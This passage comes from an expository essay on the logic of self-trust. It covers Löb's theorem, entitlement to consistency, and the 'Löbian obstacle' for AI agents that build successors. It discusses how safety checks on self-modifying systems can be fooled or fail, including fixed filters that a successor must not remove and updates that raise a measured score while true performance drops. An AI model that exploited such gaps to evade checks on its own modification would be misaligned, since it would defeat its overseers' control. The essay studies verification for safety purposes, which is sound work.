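He draws on the philosophers Crispin Wright and Tyler Burge. Wright asked what gives people the right to rely on very general assumptions, such as the existence of an external world. He thought that the argument "I seem to see my hands, so I have hands, so there is an external world" begs the question, because its first step is reasonable only if there is an external world. He answered that people are entitled to rely on such an assumption without evidence if they have no sufficient reason to think it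 false, and if any attempt to justify it would use further assumptions that are no more secure. Burge distinguishes two kinds of warrant for a belief, justification and entitlement. He wrote in 1998 that our belief in the consistency of arithmetic seems thoroughly warranted, and that no proof adds significantly to its grounds.

Wright's entitlement is only to rely on the assumption, not to believe it. Horsten describes three steps by which a mathematician could get from relying on the consistency of PA to believing it. At the start, she believes the axioms of PA without reservation and has justification for them, but has never considered whether PA is consistent.

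1. She notices that she is disposed to accept every axiom of PA, including any instance of induction someone might show her, and concludes by induction on proofs that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
2. She realises that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to PA would collapse. She can now either become more cautious about PA or keep her full belief in it. If she keeps it, she would be irrational not to believe that PA is consistent.
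3. She works out how to code proofs as numbers and sees that the arithmetical sentence Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. She therefore comes to believe Con(PA).

Horsten places the change from justification to entitlement in the second step. Nothing there justifies the reasoner's belief in consistency. She makes explicit something she was already relying on and was entitled to rely on. Horsten checks that the inductions in the first and third steps, though they go beyond the language of PA, prove no new arithmetical statements, so they do not prove the consistency of PA. He makes no such claim for uniform reflection or for the statement that everything PA proves is true.

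Halbach calls this a sleight of hand. Proving soundness is hard work, and logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating their rules of inference. He says he would not accept Horsten's trick in a logic exam in place of a proof by induction. Horsten could fairly answer that he isn't offering a proof. But Halbach has identified the weak point in the second step, where the mathematician has to choose between becoming more cautious and keeping her full belief in PA. By reflecting, she learns that full belief in PA requires belief in its consistency, but she gains no reason to keep that full belief. Horsten himself describes mathematicians who, after such reflection, would accept the standard axioms of set theory only provisionally.

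The disagreement is partly about justification in general. In *Soundness arguments and transmission*, Zicchetti (2023) asks whether someone can become justified in believing that PA is sound by arguing that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Liberals about justification think that one can be justified in believing the axioms without first having a warrant for their consistency. On their view, the argument can justify its conclusion, and a reasoner with a concept of truth does not need Horsten's entitlement. Conservatives think that the warrant for consistency has to come first, so the argument begs the question in the same way as the argument about the hands.

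Horsten's second step also needs changes for a reasoner with limited resources. An agent that can handle proofs of at most n symbols will never derive a contradiction whose proof is longer than that. Brauer mentions inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions are too long for anyone to find, an idea he traces to Parikh, and points out that one could safely use such a theory in practice. So to use T as a tool, the agent needs to rely only on the finite consistency statement Con_T(n), which T itself usually proves in polynomially many symbols. The agent relies on Con(T) only if it also believes that T's axioms are true, since inconsistent axioms can't all be true, however long the shortest contradiction is. It is unclear whether an agent that merely uses T believes its axioms in this sense, and *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* notes that philosophers have paid much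 less attention to such weaker forms of acceptance.

### When a reasoner has no entitlement

The entitlement Horsten describes depends on the mathematician being justified in believing the axioms of PA from the start. He contrasts her with a follower who believes whatever a guru teaches only because he assumes the guru is holy. The follower may notice that he relies on the guru and come to believe that the guru is reliable, but he isn't entitled to that belief. He was never justified in believing the teachings, and noticing his reliance doesn't change that.

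A reasoner also has no entitlement if it has good reason to think T is inconsistent. This excludes anyone who accepts PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, since that theory proves its own inconsistency. A consistency statement written with an unusual provability formula, such as Rosser's, doesn't help either. The mathematician may be entitled to believe Con(PA) without knowing it, if her justified beliefs about the axioms are true only by luck.

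The hardest cases are reasoners who have no way to notice that their axioms are wrong. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege had derived arithmetic. Before that, Frege could have followed Horsten's steps and concluded that his system was consistent, and he would have felt as entitled to that belief as someone reflecting on PA.

If Frege was not justified in believing his axioms, he had no entitlement. Whether a reasoner has the entitlement then depends on facts it may be unable to check, so it can't use the entitlement to find out whether T is sound. If Frege was justified, because people can have good reasons for believing something false, then he was entitled to a false belief. Ordinary justification is fallible too, but it usually comes with evidence that would be less likely if the belief were false, whereas Frege's reflection would have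 gone exactly the same way whether or not his axioms were consistent.

An outside observer can therefore use entitlement to judge when a reasoner is behaving properly, but it is of little use to a reasoner that wants to know whether its axioms are safe. Entitlement resembles Willard's "instinctive faith" in this respect. Unlike instinctive faith, Horsten's entitlement requires the reasoner to be justified in believing its axioms, and that justification can be better or worse.

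### What this means for the lost proof

The agent's log records that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. If accepting T commits the agent to reflection, then the agent is committed to □φ → φ and can conclude φ from an accurate log entry, whatever form φ has. Local reflection is enough for this, and Brauer defends it for theories that are certain.

Horsten's entitlement covers only Con(T), so it justifies using some entries but not others. Con(T) is enough if φ has the form "every number passes the test A", as Goldbach's conjecture does. But suppose φ says that for every number x there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2. Checking particular numbers could never refute this statement, and a consistent theory might prove it even if it were false. To use this entry, the agent would need an entitlement to reflection. Horsten leaves open whether such an entitlement exists, and suggests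 that it may require new mathematical axioms or concepts such as truth.

When the log records a bound n on the length of a proof of φ, the agent can manage without implicit commitment or entitlement, because T itself proves □_n φ → φ. That proof may be too long to be practical, while a reasoner that has adopted reflection as an axiom needs only a few lines. Here implicit commitment and entitlement mainly save computation, but they require an assumption that covers proofs of every length. They matter more if both the bound and the proof are missing from the log. The agent then knows only □φ, and by Löb's theorem any proof of □φ → φ in T yields a proof of φ.

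The two views also differ on what happens if the agent later finds an accurate entry for a proof of 0=1. Horsten's entitlement would lapse, because the agent would have good reason to think T is inconsistent, and it would have to reconsider only what it had based on T. On the commitment view, the agent would remain committed to the soundness of T, and therefore to 0=1, until it gave up one of T's axioms or rules.

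## Whether an agent that builds successors needs self-trust

The agent with the log has a record of a proof that once existed, but an agent about to build a successor has to decide whether to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. It will never see those proofs if it switches itself off after building the successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares took it up in *Vingean Reflection* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. They asked how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. "Vingean" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do.

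### The Löbian obstacle

The argument that such an agent needs self-trust has five steps.

1. The agent takes an action only after proving in its theory T that the action is good for its goal.
2. It cannot work out in advance every action that a more capable successor will take.
3. It therefore has to argue in general terms. The successor acts only on its own proofs, so the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.
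4. By Löb's theorem, if the successor also uses T, the agent can prove this only for actions that T already proves to be good.
5. So the agent can approve only a successor whose theory T proves to be sound. Such a theory cannot contain all of T, and the successor faces the same restriction when it builds a successor of its own.

Let Good(b) mean that if action b happens, it is good for the goal. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor does b only if □Good(b). To approve the successor, the agent needs to get from □Good(b) to Good(b). This requires the conditional □Good(b) → Good(b), which the agent with the log also needed.

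The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates the second step with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a rule that an agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action b". A list of open problems, also called *Vingean Reflection*, contrasts this kind of reasoning with backward induction, which works out what to do in every later situation before choosing the first action. An agent that could use backward induction would not need to trust its later choices, but the calculation is far too long for most real problems.

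### Three generations

Suppose the goal is to keep a power grid from ever overloading. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus uniform reflection for PA, and let T₂ be T₁ plus uniform reflection for T₁. Agent A₀ uses T₀, A₁ uses T₁, and A₂ uses T₂.

A₀ runs the grid and closes a switch only when PA proves that this is safe. A₁ is considering whether to build A₀. It can't predict which switches A₀ will close, but T₁ proves that whatever PA proves is true, and therefore that building A₀ is safe. A₂ is considering whether to build A₁. It doesn't know whether A₁ will build A₀ or do something else, but A₁ will act only on proofs in T₁, which T₂ proves sound. So A₂ can approve A₁, and indirectly everything A₁ approves.

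A₀ cannot use this argument to approve a copy of itself. It can approve an agent that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves uniform reflection for every finite list of its own axioms. So the chain can continue with theories weaker than PA, but each generation has induction for fewer formulas than the one before.

The loss can affect what an agent can do. Unlike PA, T₁ can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, by applying reflection to PA's proofs of the individual cases. If an agent may start a program only after proving that the program halts on every input, A₁ can start one that computes these sequences, but A₀ can't.

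Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations. But even an agent that uses T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, has to give its successor some particular T_n, which leaves at most n more steps before PA. A chain that starts from any infinite ordinal also ends after finitely many steps, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

With a limit on proof length, every generation can use the same theory, but the limit shrinks with each generation. If vouching for proofs of j symbols takes about j³ symbols, the limits fall from 10^18 to 10^6 and then to 100. If it took only 10j symbols, they would fall from 10^18 to 10^17 and then to 10^16. Ideally, a more capable successor could rely on far longer proofs than the agent that built it, but the bounded form of Löb's theorem still prevents the agent from vouching for such a successor with a short proof.

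### Choosing an algorithm before time runs out

An agent can run into the obstacle without setting out to reason about itself. Suppose it has one hour for a task that earns points. For the first 30 minutes, it examines pairs of an algorithm B and a proof that B will earn at least U points in the remaining time. It then runs the algorithm with the highest guaranteed score.

One candidate, B, works the same way. It would spend 15 minutes looking for an algorithm C with a proof Q of its value, then run C for the last 15 minutes. To guarantee that B earns 80 points, the agent has to prove, without having Q to check, that the C which B chooses will earn the score stated in Q. Without such a guarantee, the agent has to allow for B picking a terrible algorithm, so it prefers a simpler candidate with a low but provable score.

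This could be a large sacrifice. An agent might spend 15 minutes finding a searcher twice as fast as itself, which then spends 7.5 minutes finding one twice as fast again, and so on. Each search would cover the same number of candidates. After ten rounds, the searcher would be 1,024 times as fast as the agent, with just over half the hour left. But each new searcher relies on proofs that the one before it has not seen.

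The agent needs a weaker form of self-trust because the task has a time limit. If the task is a computation, running C settles whether it earns 80 points in 15 minutes. A false proof that it does would contradict a written record of the run, and a finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is enough to rule that out, provided n is large enough to cover the record. At a billion steps a second, 15 minutes is 900 billion steps, and the agent's own search has only twice as many. The agent might just have time for a proof of Con_T(n) about as long as n, but not for one whose length grew as n³.

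If there were a much shorter proof that B can be trusted about a particular C, then by the bounded form of Löb's theorem there would also be a short proof of C's value. The agent could have searched for that proof itself, so it would not need B.

The order in which an agent considers proofs can also matter. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a chain can quit, continue the chain or explode. The chain can approve its own continuation if each agent considers quitting first, continuing second and exploding last, because even if PA were inconsistent, an agent would only quit too early. The approval fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches the right conclusion about continuing. The post concludes that such chains are not a robust foundation for trust in successors.

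### A chain that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a chain of agents whose theories never fall below some fixed strength. One idea is to let each theory T_n consist of PA plus reflection for T_{n+1}, so every agent can approve the next.

These theories are all inconsistent. Let Y be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent". If PA proved Y, each T_n would prove that T_{n+1} is inconsistent. But each T_n also proves, by reflection, that T_{n+1} is consistent, so every T_n would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □Y → Y. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Y.

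The 2013 paper avoids this by adding a condition to the axioms. Let ψ(n) say that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. The axioms of T_n become

ψ(n) → (□_{T_{n+1}} φ → φ)

where □_{T_{n+1}} means provability in T_{n+1}. For each particular n, PA proves ψ(n) by calculation, so every agent can still approve the next. But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, so the argument for inconsistency no longer works. If ZF is consistent, so are all these theories.

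This meets the stated requirements, since every theory contains PA and proves the next one sound. But it exploits a loophole, because the requirements don't say that the axioms must be true. By the argument about Y, adding "ZF is consistent" to any T_n still produces a contradiction, so every T_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. Each agent can trust its descendants only by accepting this claim, which almost every mathematician thinks is false.

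Another failed repair shows that it is easy to pass on a rule that permits everything. Suppose an agent may take action b if b is good, or if T proves that this same rule permits b:

P(b) ↔ Good(b) ∨ □P(b)

T proves □P(b) → P(b) directly from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P(b), so the rule permits every action, however harmful. Parent and successor would agree perfectly about what the successor may do, but their agreement would not rule out any action.

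### The procrastination paradox

Requiring true axioms rules out every endless chain of this kind. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that if each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models, so none is true of the ordinary numbers.

To see why, suppose that a line of agents wants someone to press a button eventually. Agent i presses it unless T_i proves that some later agent will. The proof in T_i considers two cases. Either agent i+1 presses the button, or T_{i+1} proves that a later agent will, in which case a later agent does, since T_{i+1} is sound. In both cases, some agent after i presses the button. So T_i proves this, and agent i doesn't press the button. The same is true of every agent, so nobody ever presses it.

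A finite chain of agents does not have this problem, because its last agent has no successor to rely on. Reducing the button's value over time might also help. If the value halves at each step, a proof that someone will eventually press the button guarantees almost no value, so an agent has a reason to press it now.

An endless chain with true axioms is possible for goals of a simpler form. "The grid never overloads" means that every moment passes a test, at least if one can compute what the grid does. Consistency is enough to trust a successor's proofs of such statements, but not its proofs of statements like "someone eventually presses the button".

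One suitable chain uses iterated consistency statements, where Con¹ is Con(PA), Con² is Con(PA + Con¹), and so on. The theory S_n is PA plus the axiom that if k is the smallest number coding a contradiction in ZF, and k is greater than n, then Con^(k−n) is true. S_n can prove S_{n+1} consistent in two cases. If ZF is consistent, so is S_{n+1}, because ZF proves its axioms. If ZF has a smallest contradiction k, calculation shows that k is greater than n, and the axiom of S_n then gives one more level of consistency than the axiom of S_{n+1} asserts. The new axioms are true even if ZF is inconsistent, since each Con^j is true. Each theory in the chain is weaker than the one before, and none is weaker than PA, but the axioms are so contrived that it is hard to see why an agent would start with them.

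### An unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, also from the 2013 paper, lets every agent use exactly the same theory. It adds a constant κ to the language of PA to stand for the number of steps for which the agent needs trust. The theory contains no information about the value of κ except in its new axioms:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1))

Here □ means provability in the enlarged theory itself. So if κ is positive, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ−1.

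Suppose each agent must prove that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent checks that building its successor is harmless, which covers the first step. The successor will act only if it proves that the κ steps after that are safe. From this, the new axiom lets the agent conclude that at least κ−1 of them are safe. With the first step, that makes the κ steps the agent had to prove safe. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, so κ does not shrink from one agent to the next.

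The theory is consistent because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n. This is what the new axioms require when κ is n+1, so they are true for that value too.

But the theory cannot prove that κ is positive. If it could, it would prove its own reflection principle for all ordinary sentences, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. The agents can prove only that they are safe for κ steps, even though their designers, reasoning outside the theory, can see that they are safe for any number of steps. It is also unclear what an agent would mean by κ.

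The countdown prevents procrastination. The theory can prove that someone will press the button within κ steps only if this is true when κ is 0, so someone has to press it at once. An agent that needs ten steps to prepare could instead aim to have the button pressed within κ + 10 steps.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a form of this reasoning in software. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, they added a reflection principle to HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They used two copies of the logic, an outer one for proving theorems and an inner one described within it. Everything provable in the inner logic is true in all its models, by an existing theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar built one particular model and wrote a procedure that matches terms of the outer logic with their counterparts in it.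 So if the inner version of φ has a proof, it is true in the model, and therefore φ is true in the outer logic.

By Gödel's theorem, this requires a new assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZF. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had previously obtained a model of HOL by assuming a model of set theory, and that the new work derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

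The inner logic cannot use the same assumption to justify another round of reflection. Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and use a version of parametric polymorphism to verify systems that repeatedly replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing. The method works in a real theorem prover, but users still have to accept the axioms that the trust depends on.

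### How much of the argument holds

Requiring an agent to act only on proofs is a design choice. It is appealing because small risks add up over many generations of successors. If each generation independently has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful change, the chance of at least one in 1,000 generations is about 63%. But the risk that PA is inconsistent does not accumulate this way, because if PA is consistent, it is consistent for every generation. An agent that could act on high confidence would have to accept this risk only once, so the Löbian obstacle is a weak reason for it to refuse to build successors.

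Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* argues that people can leave the problem to AI systems, because a system with human-level reasoning would judge the reliability of other systems as well as humans do. This seems right about ability, but people would need good reason to trust the system's judgement and aims before delegating the task to it.

It is harder to dispute that an agent cannot predict a more capable successor in detail, but the agent still doesn't have to prove that everything the successor proves is true. It needs only the successor's conclusions about actions to be true, and perhaps only those with proofs under a certain length. Sometimes it doesn't need to rely on the successor's proofs. For example, if a circuit breaker cuts the current at a fixed level, the agent can prove that the grid won't overload, whatever the successor believes. This requires that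 the successor be unable or unwilling to remove the breaker, which is why Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties persist in agents that maximise expected utility.

An agent can also prove that an exact copy of itself, given the same inputs, would choose the same actions. If the agent is willing to keep running, it has no obvious reason to reject the copy, though it can't prove that either of them will choose well. The obstacle arises because the agent demands from its successor an absolute guarantee that it doesn't have for its own future.

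Using a weaker theory for each successor is probably a minor problem in practice. Designers who accept PA can also accept many rounds of reflection, and a 13-digit number can specify a trillion of them. The stronger objection is that people do not seem to need a countdown when they think about improving themselves, so these repairs may not capture how a capable reasoner justifies its trust.

Current AI systems do not derive their actions from axioms, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit which successors they can approve. But the part of the argument about prediction still applies, because developers, and systems that propose changes to their own code, have to judge a new system without knowing everything it will do. They usually rely on tests, reward models or automated reviewers instead of proofs.

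### Automated approval of improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an automated check can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. It treats agents as programs and gives a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise.

No check that always reaches a decision can get every case right. Let p be a program with score 0. For any such check, one can write a program q that runs the check on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the check accepts and 1 if it rejects. So q is an improvement on p exactly when the check rejects it. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for a procedure that only has to find one improvement among a list of proposals, and show that randomness does not help. Hiding the check from the system that proposes updates makes q harder to write, but such a q still exists.

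As Moser and colleagues note, the result about checks is close to Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The result also concerns a demanding standard, that a check must judge every update correctly. Avoiding bad updates is easy on its own, since a check can reject everything. A more useful design accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), which rewrites its own code only after finding such a proof. Moser and colleagues show that a check of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. They call it sound by construction, but they assume that its proof system is sound. An agent using the same system cannot prove that assumption, so the Löbian obstacle remains.

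Bounded evaluation avoids these impossibility results, but only if the score is also bounded, for example if a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. A procedure can then run a limited number of proposals up to that step limit and return an improvement if there is one among them. The program q is no longer a problem, because running the check inside q takes more steps than the limit allows.

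This works by dropping the premise that nobody can predict the successor. Running each candidate shows what it does. That is reasonable for a short task in a simulation, but it doesn't show what happens after the time limit.

In one instance of a construction by Moser and colleagues, a program solves all ten tasks on a test but exceeds the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update solves one task quickly, fails one completely, and leaves the other eight slow. The measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The check was right about the measured score, and no program was trying to deceive it. Running the tests again with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

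Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This also follows from Rice's theorem. Considering only finite hardware makes the safety of any one fixed machine decidable, though checking it may take too much computation, but it does not provide an algorithm that certifies safety across all finite machines. The paper also claims that any bounded verification method that does not reject correct evidence will approve every step of some sequence of modifications while the system remains unsafe.

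Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates of safety. This is too strong as a claim about individual systems. A program could rewrite most of its code every day but send every output through a fixed filter, which it cannot alter and which blocks anything unsafe. Its behaviour would keep changing, yet one proof about the filter would cover every future version. The paper treats such shields as sacrificing some generality, exactness or speed of verification. This program gives up the ability to rewrite its filter, and the proof rules out only what the filter defines as unsafe.

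## Acting on proofs without asserting that they are sound

The Löbian obstacle arises only for an agent designed to take an action only after proving in T that the action is good. An agent that could act on a proof it hasn't seen, without first proving that such proofs are sound, might avoid the obstacle.

### A machine and its assistant

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that reasons in T and may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence φ. M builds an assistant, M′, which looks for proofs in T and alerts M when it proves φ. M knows that M′ reasons correctly in T, so when the alert comes, it knows □φ. But M can't infer φ from □φ, so it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

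The agent with the log has the same problem, except that it has nobody to fetch the proof from.

The simplest repair is to let a reasoner act on □φ in any way it could act on φ. M can then act on the alert, and the agent can act on its log entry. The rule concerns actions and adds no axioms to T, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

Weaver gives two cases that this rule doesn't cover. In the first, the action requires ∀n φ(n), but M has proved only that each φ(n) is provable. M can't always infer ∀n φ(n) from this, because T also proves that each member of Artemov's consistency series is provable, and the same inference there would give Con(T). In the second, which Cameron Freer suggested, M has proved "φ or □φ" but neither φ nor □φ. If T is sound, φ is true in either case, but the rule doesn't allow M to act on it.

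Ignoring every □ would let a reasoner draw too many conclusions. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0=1". Without the two references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is false if PA is consistent.

### Assertibility

Weaver adds a predicate for sentences that are assertible, meaning that they have a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible". The axioms are:

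1. ■(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∨ ■ψ)
2. ■(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∧ ■ψ)
3. ∃n ■φ(n) → ■∃n φ(n)
4. ■∀n φ(n) ↔ ∀n ■φ(n)
5. ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ)
6. φ → ■φ

Weaver calls the sixth axiom capture. He leaves out its converse, ■φ → φ, which he calls release. Assuming release would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that use release, and he considers this circular. For a similar reason, he doesn't assume excluded middle for sentences that contain ■.

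Adding release would make the theory inconsistent, as a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬■L shows. If L holds, then ¬■L holds, but capture gives ■L, so L is false. With release, ¬L would imply ¬■L, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. Without release, this argument proves only ¬L.

Let T■ be T together with these axioms, induction for formulas containing ■, and a "jump" axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. From here on, □ means provability in T■. Weaver shows that T■ proves

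∀x (□x → ■x)

where x ranges over codes of sentences. The proof is the usual argument for soundness with "assertible" in place of "true". The jump axiom covers the other axioms, and capture covers the jump axiom. Modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, so by induction every line of every proof is assertible. In this sense, T■ "effectively verifies" its own soundness. The theorem covers all proofs in T■, including those that use ■, so the agent doesn't need a sequence of ever stronger theories.

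Löb's theorem permits □φ → ■φ because the conclusion is ■φ, not φ. Replacing φ with ■φ gives □■φ → ■■φ. If T■ could also reduce ■■φ to ■φ, it would prove □■φ → ■φ. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove ■φ for every φ, including 0=1. Weaver proves that this doesn't happen if T's axioms are true, because T■ then proves no false arithmetical sentence, even with any number of ■s in front of it.

The agent also gets a new rule that if φ licenses an action, so does ■φ. This settles both difficult cases. If each φ(n) is provable, then each is assertible, and by axiom 4 so is ∀n φ(n). If M proves "φ or □φ", then ■φ follows from either half. The false conditional about PA remains unlicensed, because the axioms of M don't allow inferring ■(φ → ψ) from ■φ → ■ψ.

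### Using the log entry

Suppose the agent with the log reasons in T■. From an accurate entry it gets □φ, then ■φ, and then it may take any action that φ would have permitted. It proves the general theorem once, and each new entry then takes only a few lines of proof. The number of lines doesn't depend on n, so the method also works for a lost proof of a billion symbols or an entry that omits n. The bounded form of Löb's theorem, which limits how short a proof of □_n φ → φ can be, doesn't restrict this method, because the agent never proves φ.

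The agent can reason further from the entry. If it can prove φ → ψ, then capture and axiom 5 give ■ψ. But every conclusion that depends on the lost proof has a ■ in front of it. Similarly, the agent can prove ■Con(T■) but not Con(T■).

But the axioms put few constraints on what ■ means. They would all remain true if every sentence counted as assertible, so if T is consistent, T■ can't prove that any sentence is not assertible. Weaver's theorem about false sentences is what keeps the rule from licensing everything, and it assumes that T's axioms are true.

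If T has a false axiom, the new rule can make the agent's errors much worse. Let T be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent if PA is, so an agent that acts only on theorems of T would act on some false sentences but couldn't justify every action. However, T■ proves □(0=1), therefore ■(0=1), and therefore ■φ for every φ, so Weaver's rule would allow the agent to take any action.

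Assertibility also can't mean that the agent could find a justification. T■ has excluded middle for sentences of ordinary arithmetic, so capture implies that for each such sentence, either it or its negation is assertible. For example, either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation is assertible, although nobody has a justification for either.

Weaver's rule applies to one sentence at a time, so it doesn't let M approve a successor that will act by itself. M can avoid the problem by letting the second machine search for proofs but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver weakens what each agent has to prove. Agent i needs to prove the statement that its action leads to the goal only with κ_i copies of ■ in front of it, where κ_i = κ_{i+1} + 1. The first agent knows that the second will prove its own statement with κ₂ copies. The step from □ to ■ adds one more, for a total of κ₁, so the first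 agent can approve the second. Every later agent can do the same. But no ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. Weaver admits the system is non-standard and thinks this is probably unavoidable.

### Belief in soundness outside the logic

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that agents should not try to prove soundness. Formulas mean nothing until something connects them with objects in the world, and whether T is sound depends on that connection. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without error and still be wrong about real games. So any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe, outside its logic, that what it proves is true. According to the post, this belief covers proofs in T from any source, which "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

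In the comments, Demski objected that this only moves the problem. If the agent believes that T is sound, its beliefs together amount to a stronger theory T′. It can trust agents that reason in T, but not agents that also believe T is sound, so it can't trust itself. He also corrected the post's claim that adding the belief as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent. That usually happens only if the axiom also asserts the soundness of the theory that contains it, as the self-referential axiom of T* did.

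The post's author replied that the second agent doesn't need the belief. If the second agent only produces proofs in T, the first needs only to believe that T is sound. Demski asked what the first agent would then do differently. The author had said that its reasoning doesn't change, which seemed to make it the same agent as before, with an unused belief in its "back pocket".

The author later suggested that both agents could reason in T′ but accept only proofs in T. Demski answered that the first agent then couldn't delegate, because any proof that delegation is good would have to use T′. If only the second agent were restricted to T, it would again be weaker than the agent that built it. The author regarded trusting another agent's proofs and trusting its actions as separate problems. Demski held that an agent hasn't overcome the obstacle until it can decide to delegate, though he later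 wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

The post seems right about lost proofs. If the log is accurate, T proves φ and everything that follows from φ in T, so an agent that copies φ from its log into its premises accepts only what T proves. The agent has to trust the log, but it needs no more trust in T than it needs to act on a proof in front of it. The same applies to M and its assistant's alert.

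Demski is right about successors, because a habit of accepting each sentence once someone has proved it gives no guidance about proofs nobody has found yet. The belief could help only if the agent used it to decide, and one would then have to explain how.

### Knowledge without introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same obstacle in the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has these principles:

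- Distribution: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- Truth: Kφ → φ.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. If the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.
- Necessitation: the agent knows every theorem of the logic.

Together they imply positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ. Necessitation, distribution and positive introspection have the same form as the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, so if the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for knowledge. The premise of that theorem is Kφ → φ, which the truth axiom asserts for every φ, so the agent knows everything, including 0=1.

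The usual logic of belief, KD45, omits the Truth principle because people can believe false things, but it requires beliefs to be consistent. The agent therefore never believes 0=1, which makes "if the agent believes 0=1, then 0=1" a theorem. By necessitation the agent believes this theorem, and by Löb's theorem it then believes 0=1.

Ahrenbach removes both kinds of introspection, for knowledge and for belief. He keeps Truth, consistent belief, distribution, necessitation and the principle that the agent believes whatever it knows. In place of introspection he adds one of two weaker axioms:

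- Reasonable Belief: Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. If the agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ.
- Supported Belief: Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. If the agent believes φ, it doesn't know that it fails to know φ.

He rejects the stronger axiom Bφ → BKφ, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, because the axiom would bring back positive introspection.

An agent modelled this way can know φ without knowing that it knows φ. When it believes φ, it can't rule out that it knows φ, but it needn't believe that it does. It also has no general belief that whatever it believes is true.

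However, the agent does know that everything it knows is true, which follows by necessitation because Truth is an axiom. If the log recorded "I knew φ", the agent could conclude φ. But the log records a proof, and treating a proof in T as knowledge already assumes that what T proves is true.

This general claim also makes the logics inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. Halbach's argument against general self-trust still works if K replaces □ and the argument starts from a sentence σ equivalent to ¬Kσ. It uses only Truth and necessitation, which Ahrenbach keeps in both logics. He insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, so neither logic meets his own standard. His definition of a "Löb-safe" logic requires only that Löb's theorem can't be derived in the harmful way.

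The logic with Reasonable Belief would be inconsistent even without Truth. Let β be equivalent to "the agent does not believe β". If the agent believes β, it believes that it doesn't believe β, and hence that it doesn't know β, which Reasonable Belief rules out. So the agent doesn't believe β. But this proves β, so the agent must know and believe β, which is a contradiction.

Weakening necessitation looks more promising, especially for a reasoner with limited resources. Necessitation and distribution make the agent logically omniscient, so it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no actual reasoner does.

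### Trust as having no reason to interfere

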